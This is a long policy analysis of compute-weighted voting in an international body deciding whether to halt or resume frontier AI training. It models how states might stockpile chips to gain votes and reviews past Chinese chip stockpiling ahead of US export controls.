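# Chip stockpiling and international AI votes weighted by computing power

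## Votes weighted by computing power: the idea and the existing proposals

Compute-weighted voting would give each state in an international body votes in proportion to its compute, meaning the computing power it has available for artificial intelligence. The body would decide whether the world's most advanced AI training stops, and later whether it starts again. Precedents for weighted voting include the World Bank, whose members vote largely according to the capital they hold in it, and the satellite organization Intelsat, whose members voted according to how much they used its network. Unlike satellite traffic, compute is what an agreement to halt training would try to restrain, and a state that expected such a vote might buy chips to have more say in it. How serious this problem is depends on how many votes a purchase could shift, and on what states and firms have done in comparable positions.

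### Chips and how to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Well-known examples are Nvidia's H100 and its successors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the H100's release price at $34,000 and attributes nearly all leading-edge production to one manufacturer, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan.

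Frontier training, the training of the most capable new models, takes many such chips because it requires so much arithmetic. The largest run of known size that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion of these a second in a 16-bit number format. At that rate, the run would take one chip about 16,000 years, or 100,000 chips about two months. It would take longer in practice, since no cluster runs at peak speed throughout. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy think tank, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, with the rest due to better chips and longer runs.

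Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing power, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* converts to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per TPU.

The conversion to H100-equivalents depends on the number format used to compare chips. One draft treaty on AI, discussed below, compares them at 16 bits. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Chips designed for 8-bit arithmetic, including the H100, run roughly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. So a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but ran no faster at 8 would count as one H100-equivalent under the treaty's definition and about half of one under Epoch AI's. This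 difference matters little in market analysis, but negotiators would know that in a voting formula it would move votes from one country to another.

### A halt, and a vote to lift it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, has published a full draft of an agreement to halt frontier training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

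The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and strong controls on misuse. If the member states vote on lifting the halt, they must judge whether the world has met conditions like these.

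Suppose three states, A, B and C, hold 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and lifting the halt takes two-thirds of the votes. A then has 60% of the votes, B 30% and C 10%. A cannot lift the halt alone, but A and C together have 70% and can lift it even if B objects. If B buys another 60,000 H100-equivalents, the total rises to 1,060,000, B's share rises to 34%, and A and C's combined share falls to 66%, just below the two-thirds they need. Without winning over another state, B now has a blocking share, which is just enough of the votes to defeat a proposal.

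In this example the purchase protects the halt. But if the treaty made the halt expire every two years unless two-thirds of the votes renewed it, the same 60,000 would let B end it. Stockpiling for votes could therefore help states that want to resume training as well as states that fear it. Which of them gains more depends on what happens when a vote fails.

### Who holds the compute now

The real distribution is far more lopsided than the example. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives estimates from October 2026, based mainly on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% everywhere else. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the US share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

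The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, compared with 10% in H100-equivalents. The gap reflects China's reliance on weaker chips and the effect of American export controls, which ban some sales abroad and require licenses for others. A formula that counted chips rather than H100-equivalents would nearly double China's votes.

Nobody knows precisely how much AI compute China has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The gap between the low and high smuggling estimates is therefore over 7% of the world's AI compute, not much less than China's whole estimated share.

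A treaty would also have to define countable holdings, the chips that the formula credits to a state. It could credit a chip to the country where it sits, the home country of the firm that owns it, or the home country of whoever uses it, and these can be three different countries. Governments own comparatively little of the world's AI compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. If the treaty credited chips by location, a government could gain votes by subsidizing foreign-owned data centers on its soil, without buying any chips.

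All of these holdings are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s in May 2026. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The total stock grew 2.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. At that pace, a state with 10% of the world's compute that bought nothing for a year would end the year with less than 4%. Under a regularly updated formula, a state would have to buy a great many chips just to keep its votes.

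### The case for weighting by compute, and the case against

Those who own the most chips lose the most from a halt and are also best placed to break it. The United States would probably never sign an agreement that let a hundred countries with hardly any AI chips decide how long it must keep its own chips out of frontier training. Even if it signed, it could later leave, since MIRI's *Summary* of its draft describes a right to withdraw on 12 months' notice. On this view, votes should be weighted by chips because states with more chips already have more power over the outcome, and because they are more likely to join a body that gives them votes to match and to comply with its decisions.

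The record of other organizations supports the claim that weighted votes encourage powerful states to join. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists easier recruitment of powerful states as the main strength of weighted voting. As an example, it says the United States did not join the International Seabed Authority because the organization refused to weight votes. It also says that weighting suited commodity organizations, which had narrow functions and easily defined criteria such as imports and exports. H100-equivalents are also an easily defined criterion, despite the trouble with number formats.

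The same overview, however, lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting and high compliance as a strength of unanimity. It also reports that security organizations are more likely than others to require unanimity. The overview is an informal review that took about 20 hours and drew partly on conversations with language models, so it is weak evidence. Still, its reasoning about compliance is easy to follow, since a state has less reason to obey decisions when others can outvote it.

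Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as the two countries without which no agreement is viable. With 72% of the votes, the United States could pass anything by itself under a two-thirds rule. China, with about 10%, could block a proposal by itself only if approval required more than nine-tenths of the votes. The argument about joining is therefore strong for the United States but close to worthless for China, which would do much better with a plain veto.

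Weighting votes by computing power could also encourage states to declare their chips. An agreement that only restricts chips gives every owner a reason to hide some. If votes were based only on chips that a state had declared and inspectors had seen, a state that hid chips would have less influence. The benefit might be modest, since a state planning to cheat would value a secret cluster more than a fraction of a percent of the votes, but few other features of a halt would reward disclosure at all.

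The central objection is that the rule rewards states for acquiring the computing power that the agreement is meant to restrain. If the halt collapses, or a state decides to break it, chips bought for votes can go straight into a training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their own plan, which lets existing chips keep operating, a government that defied the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could react. A voting rule that enlarged national stocks would leave others even less time to react.

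It is less clear how much vote weighting would enlarge chip stocks. AI companies already want more chips than they can get, and Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. While TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory are selling all they can produce, a government buying for votes would mostly outbid other buyers, which would affect who holds the chips more than how many exist. This limit weakens over time, because higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, and a halt would itself remove much of the commercial demand that now keeps chips scarce, leaving more for a government that wanted votes.

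### Voting rules in the published proposals

No published proposal appears to weight votes directly by chip holdings, so compute-weighted voting is a possible design rather than a plan that any government or institute is promoting. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the AI treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most instead use training compute to decide which models to regulate, with suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Their own proposed treaty would give an international network of AI safety institutes authority to pause development.

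The MIRI draft does not weight votes. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. The head of that body can change the training thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either country can therefore keep the halt in place indefinitely, regardless of how many chips anyone holds. Chips could still help a country outside the council gain a seat. Scher and colleagues leave the council's membership to negotiation, based on the parties' relative advantages going into the talks, and a large national stock of compute would be one such advantage.

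In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" with weighted votes in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would build AGI under joint control, and its members would give up frontier training of their own. Its purpose is to develop AGI rather than halt development, although MacAskill hopes that a near-monopoly would leave room to pause for months at critical points.

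Votes in this plan are based on equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founding members 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes. For these decisions, the main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

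That omission could also let the United States pass major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and the count left out their voteless shares, the American 52% would become 52 out of 77, or 67.5%.

Rewarding equity is also safer than rewarding chips. A state that wants more votes in MacAskill's project puts money into it, whereas under compute weighting the state would add to its own stock of hardware.

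### When states could stockpile

Anticipatory stockpiling means buying more, or buying sooner, because a coming rule will reward or restrict holdings. A vote on AI training could prompt it in three periods, with a different motive in each.

A state that buys chips before talks begin has no voting formula to exploit and can only guess that compute will count for something. Forethought's note describes a version of this strategy. In it, MacAskill lists ways other democracies could press the United States to accept a joint project, including buying as many chips as they can and promising to use them only within such a project. He concedes that many of the pressures on his list look far-fetched today but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe AGI is close. Buying chips this way could help a state even if the eventual treaty had no weighted votes, because it would strengthen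 the state's bargaining position on seats and terms. It would also be nearly impossible to distinguish from ordinary investment in AI.

During talks, the parties may know that votes will depend on compute before they agree on a reference date, the day or averaging period on which the formula measures holdings. Every chip that arrives before that date could then count. If the world's stock of compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year through two years of negotiation, about 85% of the compute in existence at the signing would have been added since the talks opened. A state building faster than its rivals would gain votes with each month of delay, so it would have a reason to prolong the talks.

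After the agreement enters into force, countries can gain votes by buying chips only if the treaty updates the weights. Each scheduled update would then set a new reference date and give countries a reason to buy chips before it. The MIRI draft would require its technical body to approve sales and transfers of AI chips, and a compute-weighted treaty with the same requirement could block purchases made only to gain votes. Without that requirement, the race for votes could continue for as long as the halt did.

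## How many votes an extra chip would buy

Under compute weighting, a state's share of the votes is its countable holdings c divided by the world total C. Buying a chip raises both numbers by one, so the share goes from c/C to (c + 1)/(C + 1). Because C is many millions, the gain is very nearly (C − c)/C².

The numerator, C − c, is the total that other states hold. A state with almost no chips gains nearly 1/C from its next one, while a state with nine-tenths of the world's compute gains only a tenth as much. So the rule gives the weakest incentive to the state that already has the most. Because the denominator is C², an extra chip also adds fewer votes as the world's stock grows. If every state doubles its holdings, the shares stay the same but the next chip adds half as many votes.

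### Shares and thresholds

A hypothetical world has 20 million H100-equivalents. State A holds 14 million, state B holds 3 million, and smaller states hold the remaining 3 million between them. The total matches Epoch AI's estimate of what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million of which were probably running by then. The split is rounded from the real one. A's share is close to that of the United States, and B's is somewhat larger than China's.

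| | A | B | Smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| B buys 1 million new chips | 66.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| A buys 1 million new chips | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Every state doubles its stock | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| B buys 1 million chips from A | 65.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% |

A million new chips add 4 percentage points to B's share but only 1.4 to A's. B's gains shrink slowly, as a second million would add 3.7 points and a third 3.4. If every state expanded its stock by the same proportion, they would all spend money without changing their shares of the vote.

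Extra votes matter most when they change what a state can pass or block. Under a two-thirds rule, A can decide alone as long as it holds at least twice as many votes as everyone else combined. The others start with 6 million, so A keeps this power until they add more than 1 million. After that, A needs an ally, but a small one is enough. If the others added 1.5 million, A would hold 65.1% of the votes, and an ally with 1.6% would restore its two-thirds majority. Winning that ally's support might well be cheaper than buying chips, because A must buy two chips for every one the others add beyond the first million.

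To block a proposal alone, B must hold more than half as many chips as everyone else combined. That means more than 8.5 million chips, or 5.5 million more than it has. If A then buys more, B can keep its blocking share by buying one chip for every two that A buys. A higher voting threshold would make blocking easier. If proposals needed three-quarters of the votes, B could block them with just under 2.7 million extra chips, and A could not decide alone even at the start.

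These thresholds make the incentive to buy chips uneven. B's first million chips give it no veto of its own, although they bring a joint veto within reach if every smaller state votes with it. The last few thousand chips before 8.5 million could be worth a lot to B, while the next few thousand could be worth very little, except as insurance against purchases by others.

### The price of a blocking share

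The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*, a Reuters story, gives a price of around $27,000 for an H200. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and finds that Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar. That works out at about $11,000 per H100-equivalent, though the figure depends on how a treaty handles number formats.

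At these prices, the million chips that take B to 19% would cost between $11 billion and $27 billion, and the 5.5 million that give it a blocking share would cost roughly $60 billion to $150 billion. A large government could afford either amount, and both are small compared with the AI industry's annual capital spending of nearly $1 trillion. But these sums cover only the chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, including its servers, costs $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to run.

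The example also understates how many chips the buyer would need, because it uses a total from the end of 2025. If the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 over the next year, in line with recent growth, it would reach 52 million chips at the end of 2026. With the same shares, B would then need 14.3 million extra chips to block alone, costing roughly $160 billion to $390 billion.

Falling prices offset some of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023. That is slower than the growth in the stock, so the cost of one percentage point of votes would rise by about three-quarters each year. A state that knew the reference date would still do best to buy late, since a chip delivered the day before would count as much as an equally powerful one installed two years earlier, and would cost less. The reason to buy early would be fear of a shortage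 as the date approached.

### How much states would spend

Economists treat spending of this kind as a contest, in which rivals spend money to win a prize, or a share of one, and the losers do not get their money back. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the standard model and applies it to lobbying, litigation and war. To fit it to chips, suppose that n identical states start with none, that each values full control of the voting body at V, and that a chip costs k. A state that buys c of the C chips gets a payoff of

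V × c/C − k × c.

It keeps buying until the votes from one more chip are worth exactly what the chip costs, which happens when V(C − c)/C² = k. Identical states buy equal amounts, so C = nc. Putting this into the equation and solving for kc gives the amount that each state spends:

kc = V(n − 1)/n².

If three states each value full control at $90 billion and chips cost $20,000, each state spends $20 billion on a million chips. Each ends up with a third of the votes, the same share it would have if they had all agreed to buy one chip each. With ten states, each spends 9% of the value of full control, and together they spend 90%. Corchón shows that total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of contestants grows, and that identical contestants would all be better off without the contest. States expecting such a race would have a common interest in a rule that stopped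 it, such as an early reference date or a cap.

Several of the model's assumptions fit chips poorly. States would start with large holdings, not with none as the model assumes, and the more chips there already are, the smaller the share of votes a new one adds. In the example with 20 million chips, the votes from B's next chip are worth at least $20,000 only if B values full control at about $470 billion or more. For A, the figure is about $1.3 trillion. Below these values, neither state would buy chips for votes.

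Whether governments would value control that highly depends on what they expect from AI. In Forethought's note on a joint AGI project, MacAskill says American leaders might see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, or they might take seriously the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid acceleration of AI progress. He thinks the first is more likely. In that case, a vote on frontier training would be an industrial policy dispute, and $470 billion would be a lot to pay to control it. In the second case, a government might think its survival depended on the vote, and its budget would limit its spending before any estimate of V did.

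In the model, half the votes are also worth half as much as full control. Dickson et al. note that research on contests has focused on prizes that go entirely to one winner, though real prizes often don't work that way. Compute-weighted voting combines shared and winner-take-all prizes, because states divide the votes but each decision goes entirely one way. The formula works tolerably well if states cannot predict how others will vote, since every extra vote has some chance of changing the result. If states know the sides in advance, the thresholds matter far more, and a state may buy either no chips or just enough to cross a threshold.

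If each state's side is known, there may be only two contestants, one bloc that wants to keep the halt and one that wants to end it. Each member benefits from chips that its allies buy, so it is tempted to leave the buying to them. Corchón shows that if every extra unit costs the same, a bloc's total spending does not depend on how many members it has. If every member of both blocs values winning at V, each bloc would therefore spend V/4, for a total of half of V, compared with 90% of V for ten separate rivals.

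States do not all pay the same price for chips. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that prices there had reached up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times what American buyers pay. In the model, if two states value control equally and one pays five or six times as much per chip, that state gets only a sixth or a seventh of the votes. With three states, one that pays at least twice as much per chip as each of the other two buys none. A country that can make chips scarce for its rivals could therefore win votes without buying any chips itself.

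### What the chips earn

If an AI chip also earns v over its life from ordinary commercial work, its votes cost only k − v, and this net cost replaces k in the formula. If the $20,000 chip earns $15,000, each of the three states still loses $20 billion in the contest but ends up with 4 million chips instead of 1 million. B's entry point in the other example falls from about $470 billion to about $120 billion. Commercial value therefore increases stockpiling in the model, and the number of chips grows without bound as v approaches k.

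For large cloud companies, v already seems to exceed k. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* put such a company's cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour in July 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying $2.74 an hour in October and that the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74, a chip covers its costs if it is rented out 43% of the time. An owner in this position wants more chips whether or not they carry votes.

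Governments would probably do worse, since they lack the cloud companies' customers and experience. But under a treaty that credited chips to the country where they were located, governments could subsidize private data centers. If those data centers were just short of profitable, a subsidy of $5,000 per chip would attract a million chips for $5 billion, less than half the cheapest purchase price above. This assumes the companies would not have built there anyway.

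### Whether extra demand would produce extra chips

All this assumes that a state willing to pay can get new chips. The main counterargument is that governments and firms already buy all they can, so a voting rule could add little to their purchases. The Daily Star reported that Chinese technology companies ordered more than 2 million H200s when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. Even a government with $100 billion to spend could not create new packaging lines for at least a year or two.

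When supply cannot expand, prices rise. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* that a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand had nearly doubled the Chinese price by April 2026. According to Benzinga, the American price rose only from about $500,000 to about $550,000 over a similar period. Much of the Chinese increase came from a cut in supply rather than new buyers, but it suggests how steeply prices can climb when buyers compete for a limited number of chips.

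Higher prices also move chips from one owner to another. Stan (November 2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s had come up for sale after a new American rule. A state that wanted more votes could buy chips like these.

Reallocation of this sort would reassure anyone who worried mainly about total compute, but states could still gain votes by buying chips. If B buys a million chips from A, B's share rises to 20%, slightly more than it would with new chips, and A's falls to 65%. A would lose its two-thirds majority after selling fewer than 700,000 chips abroad, and B could reach a blocking share by buying about 3.7 million existing chips from others instead of 5.5 million new ones. A fixed supply makes each chip more expensive, but each purchase also shifts the vote more, since every vote that one state gains comes from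 another.

Many sales would not change how many votes each country has. If the treaty credited chips by location, the American government would gain no votes by buying chips from Microsoft that were already in the United States. Any other state that wanted to buy chips at scale would eventually have to approach the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and the American government could refuse to let the chips leave the country.

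The claim that everyone already buys all the chips they can is also weaker now. At the end of November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had built up within weeks. A few weeks of unsold servers do not prove that the shortage is over, but while the surplus lasts, a government could buy extra compute immediately without outbidding anyone. If rents fell to $1.17 an hour, even a large cloud company renting out its H100s around the clock would only break even, and some chips might then sell only because they carried votes.

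A state can own more chips than it has the power and buildings to run. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August 2026 that most H200s licensed for Chinese customers had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. By November about 600,000 were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nobody was keeping these chips for votes, but if B in the example acquired the same number and left them in storage, its share would rise from 15% to 17.5%.

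Today an idle chip earns nothing while better ones are released. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, the cost of matching a chip's performance falls by about a third each year. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents worth $20 billion would lose more than $6 billion in value during their first year in a warehouse. Under compute-weighted voting, the owner would get votes in return for that loss, and would save on electricity and construction by leaving the chips in storage. Some governments might find this worthwhile, particularly if they expected only one important vote and could resell the chips afterward.

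How many votes idle chips would earn depends on how the treaty counts chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that a treaty body might use as a starting point, is meant to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are running. It doesn't explicitly adjust for chips that owners have retired. A formula built the same way would give chips in a warehouse as many votes as the same chips running in a data center. If the formula counted only running chips, states would also need power and buildings, which take longer to obtain and are much easier for inspectors to see. But this would also reward states for running chips they might otherwise leave switched off, which is an odd incentive for a treaty on halting AI training.

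### Chips as leverage before talks

MacAskill suggests that other democracies buy up chips and reserve them for a joint project. This relies on what the United States would lose without those chips, so it doesn't require a voting formula. He wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so a large stock of chips held by friendly countries would be useful to it.

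The coalition has the most leverage when chips are scarce, because every chip it buys is one that American companies cannot have. Supply limits therefore help a state that is trying to bargain, though they would frustrate one trying to enlarge the world's stock of chips. If sellers have unsold servers, American companies can buy those instead.

A coalition that kept the promise by reserving a million H100s for a project that did not yet exist would give up about $24 billion a year in rent, assuming October's prices and constant use. The United States might reasonably expect such a coalition to lose patience, or some of its members to start renting out their share. In Forethought's note, MacAskill argues that such threats might not need to be very credible, because the project would require little of the United States, which would still control most of what happened.

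Export controls are a more serious weakness, because most of the chips the coalition would want come from American companies, and the American government can forbid their sale. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany need stockpiles less, since they could threaten to withhold equipment that chipmaking depends on. MacAskill also lists that threat, which requires no purchases. Stockpiling suits rich democracies that have no such equipment to withhold, and they would have to buy chips before the American government saw the purchases as a threat.

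Governments could also place large orders for future delivery instead of holding chips now. MacAskill proposes that the joint project make such commitments to reduce uncertainty for Nvidia and TSMC, so that they expand production. A coalition could use the same commitments for bargaining, with less money tied up in idle hardware. Over a few years, though, the orders would loosen the supply limits that the main counterargument depends on. MacAskill accepts that the expansion would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over its development. If a treaty were meant to halt training, the same orders would increase the amount of compute it had to restrain.

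His draft treaty gives countries two more reasons to buy chips early. One listed benefit of membership is being able to buy frontier chips, so a country that doubted it would join, or be let in, would have reason to stock up before the project began. Members can also contribute goods and services as well as money, so if the project accepted chips as payment for equity, a government that had bought them for bargaining could exchange them for votes.

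## Chip buying before US export controls took effect

Since 2020 the United States has repeatedly cut Chinese companies off from advanced chips, and the companies have usually expected it. Their purchases before each cutoff are the closest real evidence on stockpiling chips ahead of a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the American export controls.

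### Huawei, 2020

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, had more warning than any later buyer. The United States restricted American companies' sales to it in May 2019. On May 15, 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment, including the processors Huawei bought from TSMC. TSMC had until September 14 to finish and deliver chips already in production. Huawei could also buy chips designed by other companies until BIS restricted those sales in August.

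TSMC took no new Huawei orders after May 15, so Huawei could use the 120 days only to speed up deliveries of chips it had already ordered. TSMC's revenue from customers in China fell from about $2.7 billion (22% of its total revenue) in the third quarter of 2020 to under $0.8 billion (6%) in the fourth.

Huawei had started stockpiling before this rule existed. Its inventories rose 73% during 2019, from 96.5 billion to 167.4 billion yuan, while its revenue rose 19%. If inventories had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have ended the year about 52 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion) lower. The inventory figures include finished phones and half-built equipment as well as chips, and few of the chips were AI accelerators. But the figures come from audited accounts and measure goods that Huawei held, whereas the evidence for the later episodes is mostly about orders and comes from unnamed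 sources.

### The A800 and H800, 2023

After BIS banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, weaker versions of the A100 and H100 that stayed within the limits. By summer 2023, Chinese companies feared that the next rule would cover these too. In August, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024 (reposted by Today in the Markets as *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions*). ByteDance had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024. It is unclear how the rest of the $4 billion was split between the A800 and the H800.

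The fear proved correct on October 17, when Nvidia (2023) told investors that a new rule would require licenses for both chips, starting 30 days after publication. In *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, Lim (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had already delivered its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before the deadline. But on October 23, the government told the company that the rule already applied to its data center chips, 25 days ahead of schedule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

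So about $1 billion of chips seem to have arrived in time, but most of the 2024 orders, which the Journal put at more than $5 billion, did not. TechNode (2023) reported that customers such as Tencent and ByteDance could no longer get any AI products from Nvidia.

Nvidia's filings confirm the dates and the chips, but not the size of the orders, for which both newspapers relied on unnamed people. Malay Mail (2023) and Data Center Dynamics took the $5 billion figure from the Financial Times, so they do not independently confirm it. The newspapers also disagree about 2024. Buyers may have ordered another billion dollars' worth between August and October, or the newspapers' sources may have counted differently.

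### High-bandwidth memory, 2024

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. China made very little of it, so Huawei needed foreign memory even for AI chips it designed itself. In August 2024 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese startups were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory because they expected new controls. China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024.

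BIS published the controls on December 2 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* and gave suppliers until December 31 to comply with those on memory. Buyers had heard rumors for about four months and then had four weeks of formal notice.

SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had built up 13 million stacks of the memory, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. The estimate doesn't separate the last four weeks from the months before, but if it is even roughly right, this is the largest stockpile in any of these episodes. A voting formula based on finished AI chips would not have counted this memory, even though Huawei could have used it to make chips that would count by a later reference date.

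### The H20, 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the October 2023 US export rule. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban. A Reuters story in The Financial Express put the total at $18 billion by mid-April. Nvidia's revenue from China in its previous fiscal year was $17 billion.

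This time buyers had no formal notice. The government told Nvidia on April 9 that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Neowin's *Nvidia reportedly left its Chinese customers uninformed about the latest chip clampdown* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia did not warn its customers, who still expected deliveries by the end of the year. When Nvidia disclosed the requirement on April 15, it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Fortune (2025) also reports this figure.

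Nvidia's accounts for the quarter show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the license requirement and another $2.5 billion of chips that it could not ship. Nvidia therefore delivered only about a quarter of the reported orders. The order figures are more reliable than those for 2023 because two news organizations arrived at similar totals and the inventory charge shows that Nvidia was preparing to deliver on a large scale.

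The reason for the orders is less clear. The Standard noted an earlier Reuters report that attributed a surge in H20 orders to demand for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's cheap models. A company could be both stockpiling chips and meeting demand. ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025. Liu reported in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* that ByteDance was hoarding them because it feared a sudden American cutoff, but also needed computing power for more than a billion users.

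### Overseas data centers, November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. A company in Beijing could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not import.

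During 2026, there were growing signs that this gap would close. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. At the end of August, Wang (2026) warned cloud companies in Southeast Asia that new limits might be coming, in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. In early November, Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The Information then published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. 황 (2026) summarized that story in Korean in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, naming seven countries that the rule might cover and saying it could arrive within the month.

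AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story from November 12, reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity abroad, some companies had asked data center operators to reserve it, and smaller AI labs were considering similar steps. They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the House bill pass the Senate. Traders had also begun stockpiling restricted chips on China's gray market. The story relies on three unnamed sources, gives no quantities, and mostly describes conversations rather than signed contracts.

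BIS (2026) announced its rule three days later, and it took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters.

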